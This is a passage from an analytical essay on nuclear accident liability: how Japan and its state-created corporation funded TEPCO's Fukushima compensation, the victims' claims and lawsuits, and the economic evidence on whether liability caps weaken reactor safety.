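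Finland's two limits affect precautions as well as compensation. If an accident at a Finnish plant did €4 billion of damage in Finland and €4 billion in Sweden, the operator would owe Finnish victims the full amount, as far as it could pay, but Swedish victims only 30% of their losses. A better filter that halved the damage in both countries would save the operator €2 billion in Finland and nothing in Sweden, where the remaining €2 billion would still exceed the cap. The operator therefore has less reason to prevent a release when the wind blows towards Sweden. If the accident happened at a Swedish plant instead, Finnish victims could claim without limit.

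## How Japan paid for Fukushima when the operator could not

Japan belonged to none of the liability conventions in March 2011, and its own law did not cap a reactor operator's liability. When a tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), became liable for all the damage. The law had required it to hold only ¥120 billion of financial security for the site. By 29 May 2026 it had paid nearly a hundred times that, ¥11.69 trillion (about $78 billion at ¥150 to the dollar), according to its record of compensation payments, *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026). Nearly all of the money came from a corporation that the government created after the accident.

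### Why the tsunami did not excuse TEPCO

Japan's 1961 nuclear compensation law makes the operator strictly and exclusively liable, with the same natural-disaster exception as the original treaties. TEPCO had a case for invoking it because the earthquake was the most powerful ever recorded in Japan. The head of the country's main business federation argued publicly that the exception should apply.

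The government disagreed. Officials had long described the exception as covering only disasters beyond imagination, such as an earthquake more than three times as strong as the one that destroyed much of Tokyo in 1923. TEPCO also had little leverage. When it asked the government for financial help in May 2011, one condition was that it not set a ceiling on compensation in advance. A shareholder later sued the state, blaming its reading of the exception for the fall in TEPCO's share price, but the Tokyo District Court accepted that reading in 2012.

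If the exception had applied, the 1961 law would have required the government only to take the measures it thought necessary to help victims. The victims, much like those of Chernobyl, would have had no operator to claim from. Even if TEPCO had only argued in court that the exception applied, evacuees might have waited years to learn whether anyone owed them money.

### Keeping TEPCO out of bankruptcy

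TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the accident, so its owners could lose no more than that, however large the damage. This made TEPCO judgment-proof, even though it was one of the largest electricity companies in the world. In a bankruptcy, bondholders owed nearly ¥5 trillion would have ranked ahead of the victims. Banks would have competed with the victims for the rest, and someone would still have had to pay to make the wrecked reactors safe.

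The 1961 law committed the state to helping an operator whose liability exceeded its financial security, but did not specify how or how much. In August 2011 parliament created the corporation to provide that help. The following year, the corporation bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it more than half of the voting rights.

The government funds the compensation by giving the corporation special bonds, which pay no interest but which the corporation can cash when it needs to. TEPCO estimates the compensation it is about to pay and applies for a grant. The corporation cashes some bonds and sends TEPCO the money to pay victims. The government borrows to cover the bonds and recovers the money over several decades, mainly from electricity companies' yearly contributions to the corporation. TEPCO counts the grants as income instead of debt, which has kept it solvent on paper.

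TEPCO had received about ¥11.56 trillion in grants when it made its 172nd application in August 2026, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), and it received more in each of the next three months. It had also received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the state, which covers earthquakes and tsunamis because private insurers do not. Fukushima Daiichi accounted for ¥120 billion of this and the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant for the rest. The financial security the law required therefore supplied less than 2% of the money.

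### What TEPCO has paid for

TEPCO's total covers compensation and decontamination. People, businesses and local bodies had received about ¥7.95 trillion in compensation by May 2026. The other ¥3.74 trillion was for removing contaminated soil and related work, which national and local governments do and then bill to TEPCO.

| Type of loss or cost | Agreed by 29 May 2026, ¥ billion |
|---|---|
| Shipping bans and customers' avoidance of local goods | 2,147 |
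| Lost value of homes, land and other property | 1,510 |
| Evacuees' mental suffering | 1,344 |
| Replacement housing | 510 |
| Residents of areas outside the evacuation zones | 474 |
| Other compensation, including lost wages and profits | 1,964 |
| Decontamination and related costs | 3,744 |
| Total | 11,693 |

The largest item includes losses far from the plant. When TEPCO began releasing treated water into the sea in August 2023, China and some other places tightened restrictions on Japanese seafood. The government allowed about ¥300 billion for the resulting compensation.

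Payments have slowed. The total was ¥11.55 trillion in late April 2025 (TEPCO, *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage*, 2025) and rose by only about ¥140 billion over the next 13 months. However, in their joint business plan of January 2026, *第五次総合特別事業計画*, TEPCO and the corporation expected the total to eventually reach ¥13.67 trillion. Their first estimate, in October 2011, was ¥1.01 trillion, and they have raised it 23 times.

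Neither total includes the cost of dismantling the ruined plant (decommissioning). That cost is TEPCO's own loss rather than harm to others, but it comes out of the same income. The economy ministry's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2024) sets out the government's estimates of all the costs and who should pay them.

| Cost, ¥ trillion | 2011–12 | 2013 | 2016 | 2024 | Intended payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
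| Compensation | 5.0 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 | TEPCO and other nuclear utilities |
| Decontamination | – | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Profit from selling TEPCO shares |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | – | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | National energy budget |
| Decommissioning | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | TEPCO |
| Total | 6.0 | 11.0 | 21.5 | 23.4 | |

The decommissioning figure is the least certain. When TEPCO wrote the 2026 plan, it had spent or expected to spend ¥5.4 trillion, and it had not yet estimated much of the cost of removing the melted fuel. Preparing to remove that fuel will take 12 to 15 years.

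### Who pays in the end

TEPCO's shareholders lost more than 90% of their investment within three months of the accident and have received no dividend since. But the rescue left them with shares they could still sell. By contrast, when Japan Airlines went bankrupt in 2010, its shareholders lost everything and its banks forgave part of its debts.

TEPCO's lenders have lost none of the money it owed them. Banks lent it about ¥2 trillion more in the weeks after the accident, and it has continued to repay its bonds. The 2026 plan asks banks to renew their loans until March 2027. Protecting lenders was the most controversial part of the rescue, because the government could have let TEPCO go bankrupt, paid victims itself and made lenders share the loss. Officials feared that a default would disrupt the electricity supply and the bond market. The rescue gives lenders less reason to check how safely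 other nuclear utilities run their plants.

Other nuclear utilities help pay for the accident, although they did not cause it. Together with TEPCO, they contribute roughly ¥195 billion a year, including ¥67.6 billion from TEPCO. TEPCO also owes a special contribution that depends on its finances and is about ¥100 billion a year under the plan. At these rates, TEPCO would repay about 57% of the compensation and the other utilities 43%, and repayment would finish around 2040.

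The other utilities' contributions resemble the American retrospective premium. But Japan introduced them after the accident, so they gave the utilities no reason to inspect one another's plants before it.

Electricity customers pay much of this cost. Utilities could include their contributions in regulated prices. Since 2020 the government has also collected part of the money through grid charges, which all customers pay, even those whose supplier has never owned a reactor. The plan was to raise ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years, or about ¥18 a month from a typical household. The government argued that earlier customers had bought nuclear electricity at prices that left out the cost of a possible accident. However, the households paying now are not necessarily the ones that benefited.

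Taxpayers bear the ¥2.2 trillion for storing soil and most of the decontamination in the worst-affected areas, which the government pays for separately. They also pay the interest on the money borrowed to fund the grants. In 2013 the national auditor estimated that recovering ¥5 trillion could take 31 years and cost ¥79.4 billion in interest, according to The Japan Times' *Taxpayers take note state may need 31 years to recoup ¥5 trillion* (2013). Asahi Shimbun's *Study* reported a later estimate that recovering ¥13.5 trillion could take 34 years and cost ¥218.2 billion in interest. Japanese interest rates were close to zero when the auditor made these estimates, and both rates and the sum involved have risen since.

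The biggest risk to taxpayers is the ¥4 trillion for decontamination. The government intends to recover it by selling the corporation's TEPCO shares at a profit, which would require TEPCO's market value to reach about ¥7.5 trillion. At the plan's assumed price-earnings ratio of 17, TEPCO would need to earn about ¥450 billion a year. The plan forecasts a profit of only ¥300 billion for the year to March 2035, which would support a value of ¥5.1 trillion. The corporation and TEPCO admit that they do not yet see a way to reach the target.

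TEPCO's finances have been getting worse. It lost ¥662.6 billion between April and December 2025, according to its *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026), after it recognised a further ¥903 billion of decommissioning costs. Its payments for compensation and decommissioning averaged ¥427 billion a year between 2017 and 2024, below the target of about ¥500 billion.

The sources of repayment also conflict, because each yen that TEPCO contributes towards compensation reduces its profit and so lowers the value of the shares that are supposed to pay for decontamination. The easiest way to increase both the contributions and the share value is to run more reactors. By the plan's estimate, restarting one large reactor at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant adds around ¥100 billion a year to its income. The Japanese state therefore has a large financial interest in restarts that its own regulator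 has to judge.

### How victims claimed

In April 2011 TEPCO began sending evacuated households provisional payments, typically ¥1 million each. In August a government committee issued guidelines on which losses TEPCO should compensate and how much to pay for common ones, such as ¥100,000 a month for an evacuee's mental suffering. Victims then claimed directly from TEPCO. The first claim form was about 60 pages long and came with a 156-page guide, which TEPCO simplified after protests.

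Most claims never went to court. TEPCO has received almost 4 million applications, many of them repeat claims by the same people, but has faced only 731 lawsuits and similar proceedings. It still had about 2,350 people working on compensation in June 2026. Of the roughly 160,000 people from the evacuation zones who qualified for payments for mental suffering, 572 had yet to claim. TEPCO says it will not refuse late claims merely because the legal deadline has passed.

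People who disagreed with TEPCO's offer could go to a free mediation centre, which has handled more than 25,000 applications and settled most of them. TEPCO promised to respect the mediators' proposals, but they were not binding. In 2014 the mediators proposed an extra ¥50,000 a month each for about 15,000 residents of Namie, an evacuated town. TEPCO repeatedly refused, and the centre gave up in 2018. Mediation worked well for individual claims, but TEPCO resisted proposals that might have set a precedent for thousands of other claims.

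The courts had their greatest effect through the guidelines. The Supreme Court made the first final decisions in the class actions in early 2022. It upheld awards of ¥1.4 billion to about 3,700 people, or roughly ¥380,000 each, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*. The committee raised its guidelines that December, which entitled about 1.48 million people to more compensation. The economy ministry put the extra cost at about ¥500 billion, more than 350 times the awards the court had upheld. About 1.36 million people had received the extra money by January 2026, according to TEPCO's *中間指針第五次追補等を踏まえた追加賠償の対応状況* (2026).

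### Who received little

Payments depended heavily on which side of a government boundary a family lived on. Households of four from the zone where residents cannot return for a long time received an average of ¥79 million for mental suffering, lost wages and similar losses. Those that owned a house and land received an average of ¥50 million more for that property.

Families in less contaminated places such as Fukushima city could choose whether to leave. Under the original guidelines, most residents of these areas received ¥80,000, and children and pregnant women received ¥400,000, whether they left or stayed. A couple with two young children would have received ¥960,000, about an eightieth of what the family from the zone received, not counting compensation for its house. The 2022 revision added ¥80,000 per person in these areas and ¥60,000 in some places farther away.

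A boundary makes it possible to pay over a million people quickly, and people outside the zones generally lost less. But a family that moved across the country to protect its children might have spent far more than ¥960,000. Such families are prominent among the more than 12,000 people who have sued. In August 2026, 176 people who had moved to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum and an apology, and dropped their claims against the state. Their lawyers called the sum insufficient, and the leader of the plaintiffs said they were too exhausted to continue, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

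Some residents want their land cleaned up, which compensation does not do. The people of Tsushima, a district of Namie, have asked the courts to make TEPCO and the state do it. They were still demanding this at a rally in Tokyo after the Sendai High Court ruled on their appeal in October 2026, according to the Communist Party newspaper, Shimbun Akahata's *故郷きれいにして返せ/津島原発訴訟原告団が東京集会/岩渕・山添氏が連帯* (2026).

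### The cases against the state and TEPCO's executives

The class actions usually named the state as well as TEPCO, because government regulators had not made TEPCO prepare for a large tsunami. In 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, including the part opposite Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the warning to calculate that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences.

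The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable. It reasoned that regulators, if they had acted, would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami, and that the actual tsunami was so much larger that it would have flooded the plant anyway. Three of the four high courts in these cases had found the state liable. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented at length and argued that regulators could also have required watertight doors and rooms.

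Lower courts have followed the ruling since. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 plaintiffs and rejected their claims against the state, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The plaintiffs had asked for ¥2.9 billion and said they would appeal, according to Zhang's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). The Tokyo District Court made a similar decision on 28 October, awarding about ¥63 million to 212 of 233 plaintiffs, or roughly ¥300,000 each, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

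A ruling against the state would probably not have increased compensation much, because the state already finances whatever the courts order TEPCO to pay. It would have moved some of the final cost from electricity companies and their customers to taxpayers, and given future regulators a clearer reason to act on a warning.

TEPCO's shareholders separately sued the company's former executives to make them reimburse TEPCO for its losses. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, thought to be the largest civil award in Japanese history. The sum covered about ¥7.1 trillion of compensation, ¥4.6 trillion of decontamination and other measures, and ¥1.6 trillion of decommissioning. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025 and also rejected the shareholders' request for ¥22 trillion, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn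 damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case still appears to be pending.

The two courts disagreed mainly about the 2002 warning. The district court found it scientifically credible, while the High Court held that it gave managers too little reason to expect such a tsunami, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* explains. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on charges of professional negligence. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by the anti-nuclear citizens' group CNIC, argues that all these decisions follow from the 2022 ruling in favour of the state.

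These cases suggest that victims might have waited years for compensation if Japanese law had required them to prove that TEPCO was at fault. Fifteen years after the accident, judges who examined the same warning still disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the tsunami. TEPCO's liability was strict, so its victims didn't have to wait for courts to settle that question.

Even if the Supreme Court restores the award, the four executives could pay hardly any of it. If each had ¥1 billion, TEPCO would collect 0.03% of the award. But losing everything he owns is a severe penalty for a manager, and TEPCO's own liability does not impose it on him.

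### American sailors and the new treaty

Several hundred American sailors and marines also claimed that radiation from the plant had made them ill. They had taken part in the relief effort off the Japanese coast, many of them aboard the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan. From December 2012 they sued TEPCO in California, and later General Electric, which had designed the reactors. They sought more than $1 billion, including a fund for medical care.

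An appeals court let the case continue in 2017, but a federal judge dismissed it in 2019. She found that Japan had the stronger interest in deciding the claims against TEPCO. She also applied Japanese law to the claims against General Electric, and that law's rule of exclusive liability protected the company. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. The sailors could still have claimed in Japan, but they would have had to prove that radiation caused their illnesses, and the American military had estimated that their doses were low.

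About 4,000 people also sued the manufacturers, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, in Tokyo, arguing that exclusive liability was unconstitutional, and lost in 2016. Since TEPCO was paying victims anyway, the main effect of exclusive liability here was to exempt three large companies from contributing. Their money could have reduced the amount that electricity customers and taxpayers have to pay.

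Japan joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) in January 2015, which brought the treaty into force three months later. Under the treaty, claims like the sailors' would go to Japanese courts from the start. Without it, Japan also faced possible lawsuits in other Pacific countries over contamination of the sea. American companies wanted protection from liability before they helped clean up Fukushima, and the US government had been urging Japan to join. The treaty's international fund does not cover the 2011 accident.

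### Whether TEPCO's liability was unlimited in practice

Supporters of unlimited liability can point to how much the victims received. A cap of ¥120 billion would have covered 1.5% of the compensation TEPCO had paid by May 2026. The Japanese government might well have paid the rest voluntarily, as West Germany paid its farmers in 1986, but it would have been free to decide which losses to cover and when to stop.

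The Supreme Court's 2022 decisions are the best evidence that the legal right mattered. They led to about ¥500 billion more in compensation for people whom the guidelines had treated less generously. If TEPCO had already reached a liability cap, the courts could not have ordered it to pay more.

A high liability cap could have covered nearly as much, though. The roughly $48 billion available for a similar accident in the United States is around ¥7.2 trillion. Excluding decontamination costs, that is about nine-tenths of the compensation TEPCO has paid so far.

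Others see the rescue as proof that TEPCO's liability was limited in practice, because the state supplied the money as soon as the bill exceeded what the company could pay. This seems right about TEPCO's owners. When the government raised its estimate of compensation by ¥1.3 trillion in 2024, it did not increase anyone's yearly contribution, so the utilities will instead pay for longer.

TEPCO may still pay far more than an operator would under a European cap. If it repays 57% of the ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, it will have contributed about ¥5.2 trillion by around 2040, more than the company was worth before the accident. That would be about a third of the estimated ¥15.4 trillion cost of compensation, decontamination and soil storage. The state could collect this much only by keeping TEPCO in business. However, some of the money comes from TEPCO's customers, and the state now owns most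 of the voting shares.

In 2010 TEPCO's shareholders could lose at most the ¥3.4 trillion their shares were worth. Decommissioning the reactors would have cost at least that much even if no radiation had left the site. So once the reactors had melted down, further harm to the neighbours could cost shareholders almost nothing more, whether or not TEPCO's liability was capped.

Parliament revised the 1961 law in December 2018. It kept operators' liability unlimited and left the required financial security at ¥120 billion.

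## Whether a liability cap makes reactors less safe

The argument that caps make reactors less safe assumes that a cap lowers what an operator expects to pay for harming others, that operators base their safety spending partly on that amount, and that nothing else, such as a regulator or an insurer, makes up for the lost incentive. A cap makes accidents more likely or worse only if all three assumptions are true, though it may be unfair to victims even if one is false.

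### How much a cap saves the operator

Economists usually measure the subsidy from a cap as what the operator would have to pay each year to insure the liability that the cap removes. Estimates for American reactors range from $3,000 to $60 million per reactor a year.

The highest estimate of the subsidy comes from *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990). Dubin and Rothwell started with what insurers charged to cover the first $160 million of damage, and with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) estimate that a worst-case accident, costing $10 billion, had a 1 in 1.25 million chance of happening each year. They fitted a curve to these figures that gave a probability for every size of accident, then added up the expected damage above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million cap,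 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes 1998), a comment on the paper of the same title by Dubin and Rothwell, found that Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of the subsidy was four to ten times too high. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million in total, but insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Part of the premium therefore covers big accidents, so the same premium implies fewer accidents overall. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's *Capping Environmental Liability* gives corrected figures of $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

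These figures also seem to be wrong. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) found that both pairs of economists had left a term out of the formula for the curve. Restoring it cut the estimated subsidy to $33,000 before 1988 and $3,000 afterwards. A rough check supports Horst. If the worst accident costs $10 billion and the cap is $7 billion, the cap saves the operator at most $3 billion. A 1 in 1.25 million chance each year of saving that much is worth $2,400 a year.

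The same problem appears to affect the Canadian estimates. For a reactor at Darlington in Ontario, Heyes and Liston-Heyes concluded that the operator, then liable for only the first C$75 million, bore at most about a sixth of the expected damage. But in their results, expected damage rises only from C$10.4 million to C$11.5 million a year when a C$10 billion accident becomes ten times as likely, which is hard to believe. If the missing term is restored and no accident costs more than C$10 billion, expected damage in the scenario with the more likely accident falls to about C$0.4 million a year, and the operator's share rises from under 1% to about a quarter.

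The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) estimated the subsidy from studies of accident damage rather than from premiums. It combined an NRC study of deaths from an accident at the Surry plant in Virginia with an Energy Department study of injuries and property damage around a plant near Philadelphia, counting $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. Its chapter *Results and Implications of the Analysis* puts the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. However, the chapter describes a $500 billion accident that happens 3 times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. It does not explain why this is so far below $600,000.

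For France, Faure and Fiore estimate that the €700 million cap gives each reactor a subsidy of between €20,000 and €2.8 million a year. They use Heyes and Liston-Heyes's method, so their estimate may contain the same error. Paying even the highest amount would use less than a tenth of the average annual profit that EDF, the French operator, made in the early 2000s. Faure and Fiore conclude that EDF could afford to insure the whole risk, but this assumes that an insurer would sell it the cover.

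| Estimate of the yearly subsidy per reactor | Under the older, lower cap | Under the newer, higher cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, US | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, US | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, US, worst accident $10 billion | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, US, worst accident $500 billion | Up to $5.1 million | Up to $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, US | – | $600,000 |
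| Faure and Fiore, France | €140,000 to €3.3 million | €20,000 to €2.8 million |

Mistakes explain much of the spread in the estimates, but the assumed damage in the worst case matters just as much. When Horst raised that damage from $10 billion to $500 billion without changing its probability, the estimate from one version of the model rose from $3,000 to $3.2 million.

Anthony Heyes later wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both American estimates, including his own, were "at best, unreliable", because the method infers the true risk from insurers' premiums and he thought insurers knew little more about that risk than anyone else. With Horst's correction, the curve fitted to the premiums implies that each reactor has a 7% chance every year of causing more than $1 million of damage outside the plant. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have about seven such accidents a year, far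 more than have occurred.

Heyes's own guess that the subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour looks far too high. For a reactor producing 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 30 cents would come to $2.1 billion a year, which is the average yearly cost of a $100 billion accident at every reactor every 48 years.

### Why the rarest accidents decide the answer

Better data on ordinary accidents would not settle the matter, because most of the expected damage may come from accidents that have never happened. Suppose damage follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities where a few huge cases make up much of the total. If the smallest accident costs m, the chance that an accident costs more than x is (m/x)^a. The tail exponent, a, determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger, and it must be above 1 for the average damage to be finite.

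The average damage per accident is then a·m/(a−1), and the average damage above a cap of K is m^a·K^(1−a)/(a−1). Dividing the damage above the cap by the total gives the fraction that the operator escapes, so the internalized share is:

1 − (m/K)^(a−1)/a

The table uses a smallest accident of €0.1 billion and compares two values of the exponent.

| | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents costing more than €0.7 billion | 5% | 12% |
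| Accidents costing more than €100 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Internalized share with a €0.7 billion cap | 75% | 25% |
| Internalized share with no cap, if the operator can pay €10 billion | 93% | 43% |

Under the same cap, an operator bears 75% of the expected damage in the first case and 25% in the second. We can't tell from the accident record which is closer to the truth. We would need to see dozens of accidents to distinguish 5% from 12%, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima have clearly cost more than €0.7 billion outside the plant. The two cases still differ widely if we assume, more realistically, that damage has a maximum. If no accident could cost more than €1 trillion, the operator's share would hardly change in the first case and would rise to 39% in the second.

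In the last row of the table, the operator's wealth replaces the cap as the limit on what it can pay. Most subsidy estimates ignore that limit, although Horst argues that the right comparison is ordinary bankruptcy law. The cap's value to an operator also can't exceed the profit it makes with the cap, because an operator facing a larger bill would close the plant. So caps lower expected payments, but by less than the subsidy figures suggest, and possibly by much less when the operator is small.

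### What the operator loses anyway

The risk of losing the reactor itself adds to the owner's incentive to prevent accidents. In the earlier example, a €300,000 upgrade halves a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a €100 billion accident. If the plant is worth €5 billion and is uninsured, the upgrade saves its owner €25,000 a year in expected plant losses. That is about seven times the €3,500 it saves in expected capped liability, but the total of €28,500 is still less than a tenth of the upgrade's price.

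The value of the plant matters more if the upgrade prevents meltdowns in general, since most meltdowns would destroy the reactor without a major release. At the earlier rate of one core melt in 19,000 reactor-years, halving the risk would save the operator about €132,000 a year in expected plant losses. It would save only €14,000 in expected liability, even if every smaller accident cost the neighbours €500 million. If the operator had another €10 billion to lose, removing the cap would add about €46,000, raising the total by a third, from €146,000 to €192,000. The operator would still refuse the upgrade. In this example the cap weakens the incentive to prevent meltdowns, but it is not the main reason the incentive is too weak.

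The costs of shutting down a plant may influence operators more than either of these. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which did no damage outside the site, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million. Horst notes that the owner reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and replacement electricity. If something similar cost a reactor's owner $300 million once in 1,000 years of operation, the average would be $300,000 a year, more than all the savings in the example combined.

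The owner of Three Mile Island had a similar experience on a larger scale. It had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement power, according to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987). State regulators also stopped it from earning a return on the undamaged reactor next door until that reactor restarted in October 1985, more than six years after the accident.

Utilities can pass some of these losses on to customers and insurers. In their example, Dubin and Rothwell put replacement power at $510 million a year but assumed that regulators would let the utility charge customers for 80% of it. Insurance was also available for up to $1 billion of property damage and, after the first six months, for replacement power. An owner with good insurance and sympathetic regulators might have much less to lose than the price of its plant suggests.

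Once the reactor is beyond saving, a cap could have more effect on the operator's incentive to limit damage, but only when the damage is more than the cap and less than what the operator owns. Suppose a filter would cut the damage from an accident from €8 billion to €4 billion. An operator with a €700 million cap would save nothing, while an uncapped operator with €10 billion in assets would save €4 billion. In the earlier €100 billion accident, even halving the damage would save neither operator anything.

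### Whether larger payments would speed up safety work

Dubin and Rothwell modelled how American utilities would respond to larger liability payments. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required computer displays of safety information, better emergency procedures and new emergency centres, but set no general deadline for these upgrades. A utility could save money by waiting, because the upgrades got cheaper as other utilities made them. In the model, the upgrades cost $17 million at first and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

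The model's typical utility waited 3.81 years to install the equipment when every owner owed $5 million after an accident at any reactor. Raising the payment to $65 million shortened the wait only slightly, to 3.58 years. But if utilities that had installed the equipment owed 30% less, the wait fell to 1.65 years.

The equipment reduced the chance of an accident at the utility's own plant by 0.003 percentage points, which saved it an average of about $2,000 a year on a $65 million payment. A 30% discount on that payment would have applied after an accident at any plant. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident somewhere was about 3% a year, so the discount would have been worth around $585,000 a year.

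This suggests that raising everyone's liability by the same amount may do little for safety, while charging riskier plants more could do a lot. But the model assumes that utilities respond to small differences in expected cost. Dubin and Rothwell quote an objection that engineers and financial analysts cannot make such fine calculations, and reply that executives behave rationally even if they can't explain their reasons. That may be true of choices executives make often, but it is less convincing for an accident that few of them will ever see.

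There is some evidence that operators weigh cost against safety. In the 1990s the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's liability cap in court. Ralph Winter, an economist who testified in the case, said an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro supported his view that the utility had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. According to the extracts in Regulation, Winter was confident that the cap made accidents more likely but did not believe anyone could say by how much.

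### How much regulators can make up

Regulation is probably the main reason an operator would install a filter that only protects the neighbours, since neither its own losses nor its capped liability would justify the expense. But Faure and Fiore point out that the operator usually knows more about its plant than the regulator does, and that rules are slow to change. An operator that bears the full cost of an accident has a reason to fix problems that no inspector has noticed. Regulators can also leave operators a lot of discretion, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island, when utilities had years of choice over when to comply with its orders.

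Fines do little to close the gap. Horst reports that the whole American industry never paid more than $8 million in fines in a year between 1975 and 1991, in 1993 dollars. The regulator's power to keep a reactor shut is a much greater threat, as Davis-Besse's owner discovered. That power does not depend on liability law, so a lower cap would not weaken it.

A cap could even make plants safer in one of the cases Horst analyses. An operator has limited money for insurance and precautions. If a cap saves it €500,000 a year in premiums, the regulator can require another €500,000 of safety spending without forcing it out of business. This works only if the regulator makes the operator spend the saving on safety, rather than letting the owners keep it, and knows which precautions are worth buying. A cap doesn't ensure either, and a regulator that can't observe the operator's precautions well needs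 liability to supplement its rules.

### Insurers as inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover to US reactors, has a direct interest in preventing accidents. According to Dubin and Rothwell, in 1987 it rated each plant on workers' radiation exposure, compliance with regulations, significant incidents and the condition of the containment building. The rating could cut a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. At the average premium of $800,000, the best-rated plant would have paid $400,000 a year less than the worst-rated.

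That is a surprisingly strong incentive, given that halving the risk in the earlier American example saved the insurer only $2,500 a year in expected payments. Premiums were far higher than official estimates of the risk could justify. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the average premium implied a chance of a serious accident at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. A percentage discount on such an expensive policy can exceed the reduction in the insurer's expected payments. But one upgrade would usually change a plant's rating only slightly, and utilities could normally charge their customers for the premiums.

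The pool also sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives operators their reports and recommendations, according to Trout, who relies on a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel. The pool has no competitors in this market, so no rival can copy its advice or offer easier terms. Insurance also gives policyholders less reason to be careful, and Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it reduces harm only if efforts like the pool's outweigh this effect. The cap on nuclear liability has already removed most of that reason, so insurance has less of it to weaken.

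These inspections depend on liability below the cap, because without it operators would have no liability to insure. The pool's loss stops at $500 million per site, so it gains from preventing a large accident but not from reducing the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion. Raising a country's cap would give the insurers more at stake only if the country also required operators to buy more insurance.

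### Utilities that police one another

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice among them. Trout describes it as very effective and gives an example from a 1996 book by Joseph Rees. When a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, it took the exceptional step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Few fines or damages awards lead to managers losing their jobs.

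INPO gets some help from insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO. But it is best known for covering the utilities' own losses, such as the cost of replacement power, which they would face with or without a liability cap.

The timing also suggests that shared liability was not the main reason for creating INPO. In 1979 a reactor owner owed at most $5 million after an accident at someone else's plant. Replacing the electricity from a closed reactor for a year could cost about a hundred times as much, so owners had far more to fear from an accident that led the government to close similar plants. Trout attributes the success of the industry's self-regulation partly to peer pressure, the constant threat of stricter rules, and owners' shared dependence on public trust.

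Shared liability may contribute more to the industry's self-policing today. The owner in the earlier American example can expect to pay about $156,000 a year for accidents elsewhere, which would easily justify a share of INPO's inspection costs. Still, INPO operated for nine years before Congress raised the maximum payment above $5 million, so it seems the industry would police itself even under a low cap.

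### What studies of real plants have found

No study appears to isolate the effect of a liability cap on reactor safety. A 2002 article in *Regulation* reported little or no hard evidence on the question, and later research has tested related questions instead.

The most relevant result comes from a 1989 study by Dubin and Rothwell, which Horst cites. If operators cared about all the damage they might do, those with more neighbours should install safety equipment sooner, but the study did not find this pattern. It did find that owners of unreliable plants installed it sooner. Both findings fit the idea that utilities think mainly about their own losses, since an unreliable plant loses money every time it stops. They are also what we would expect if the cap had removed the extra liability of a plant near a city. But the regulator might have pushed the worst-performing plants hardest, and the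 study had no uncapped plants for comparison.

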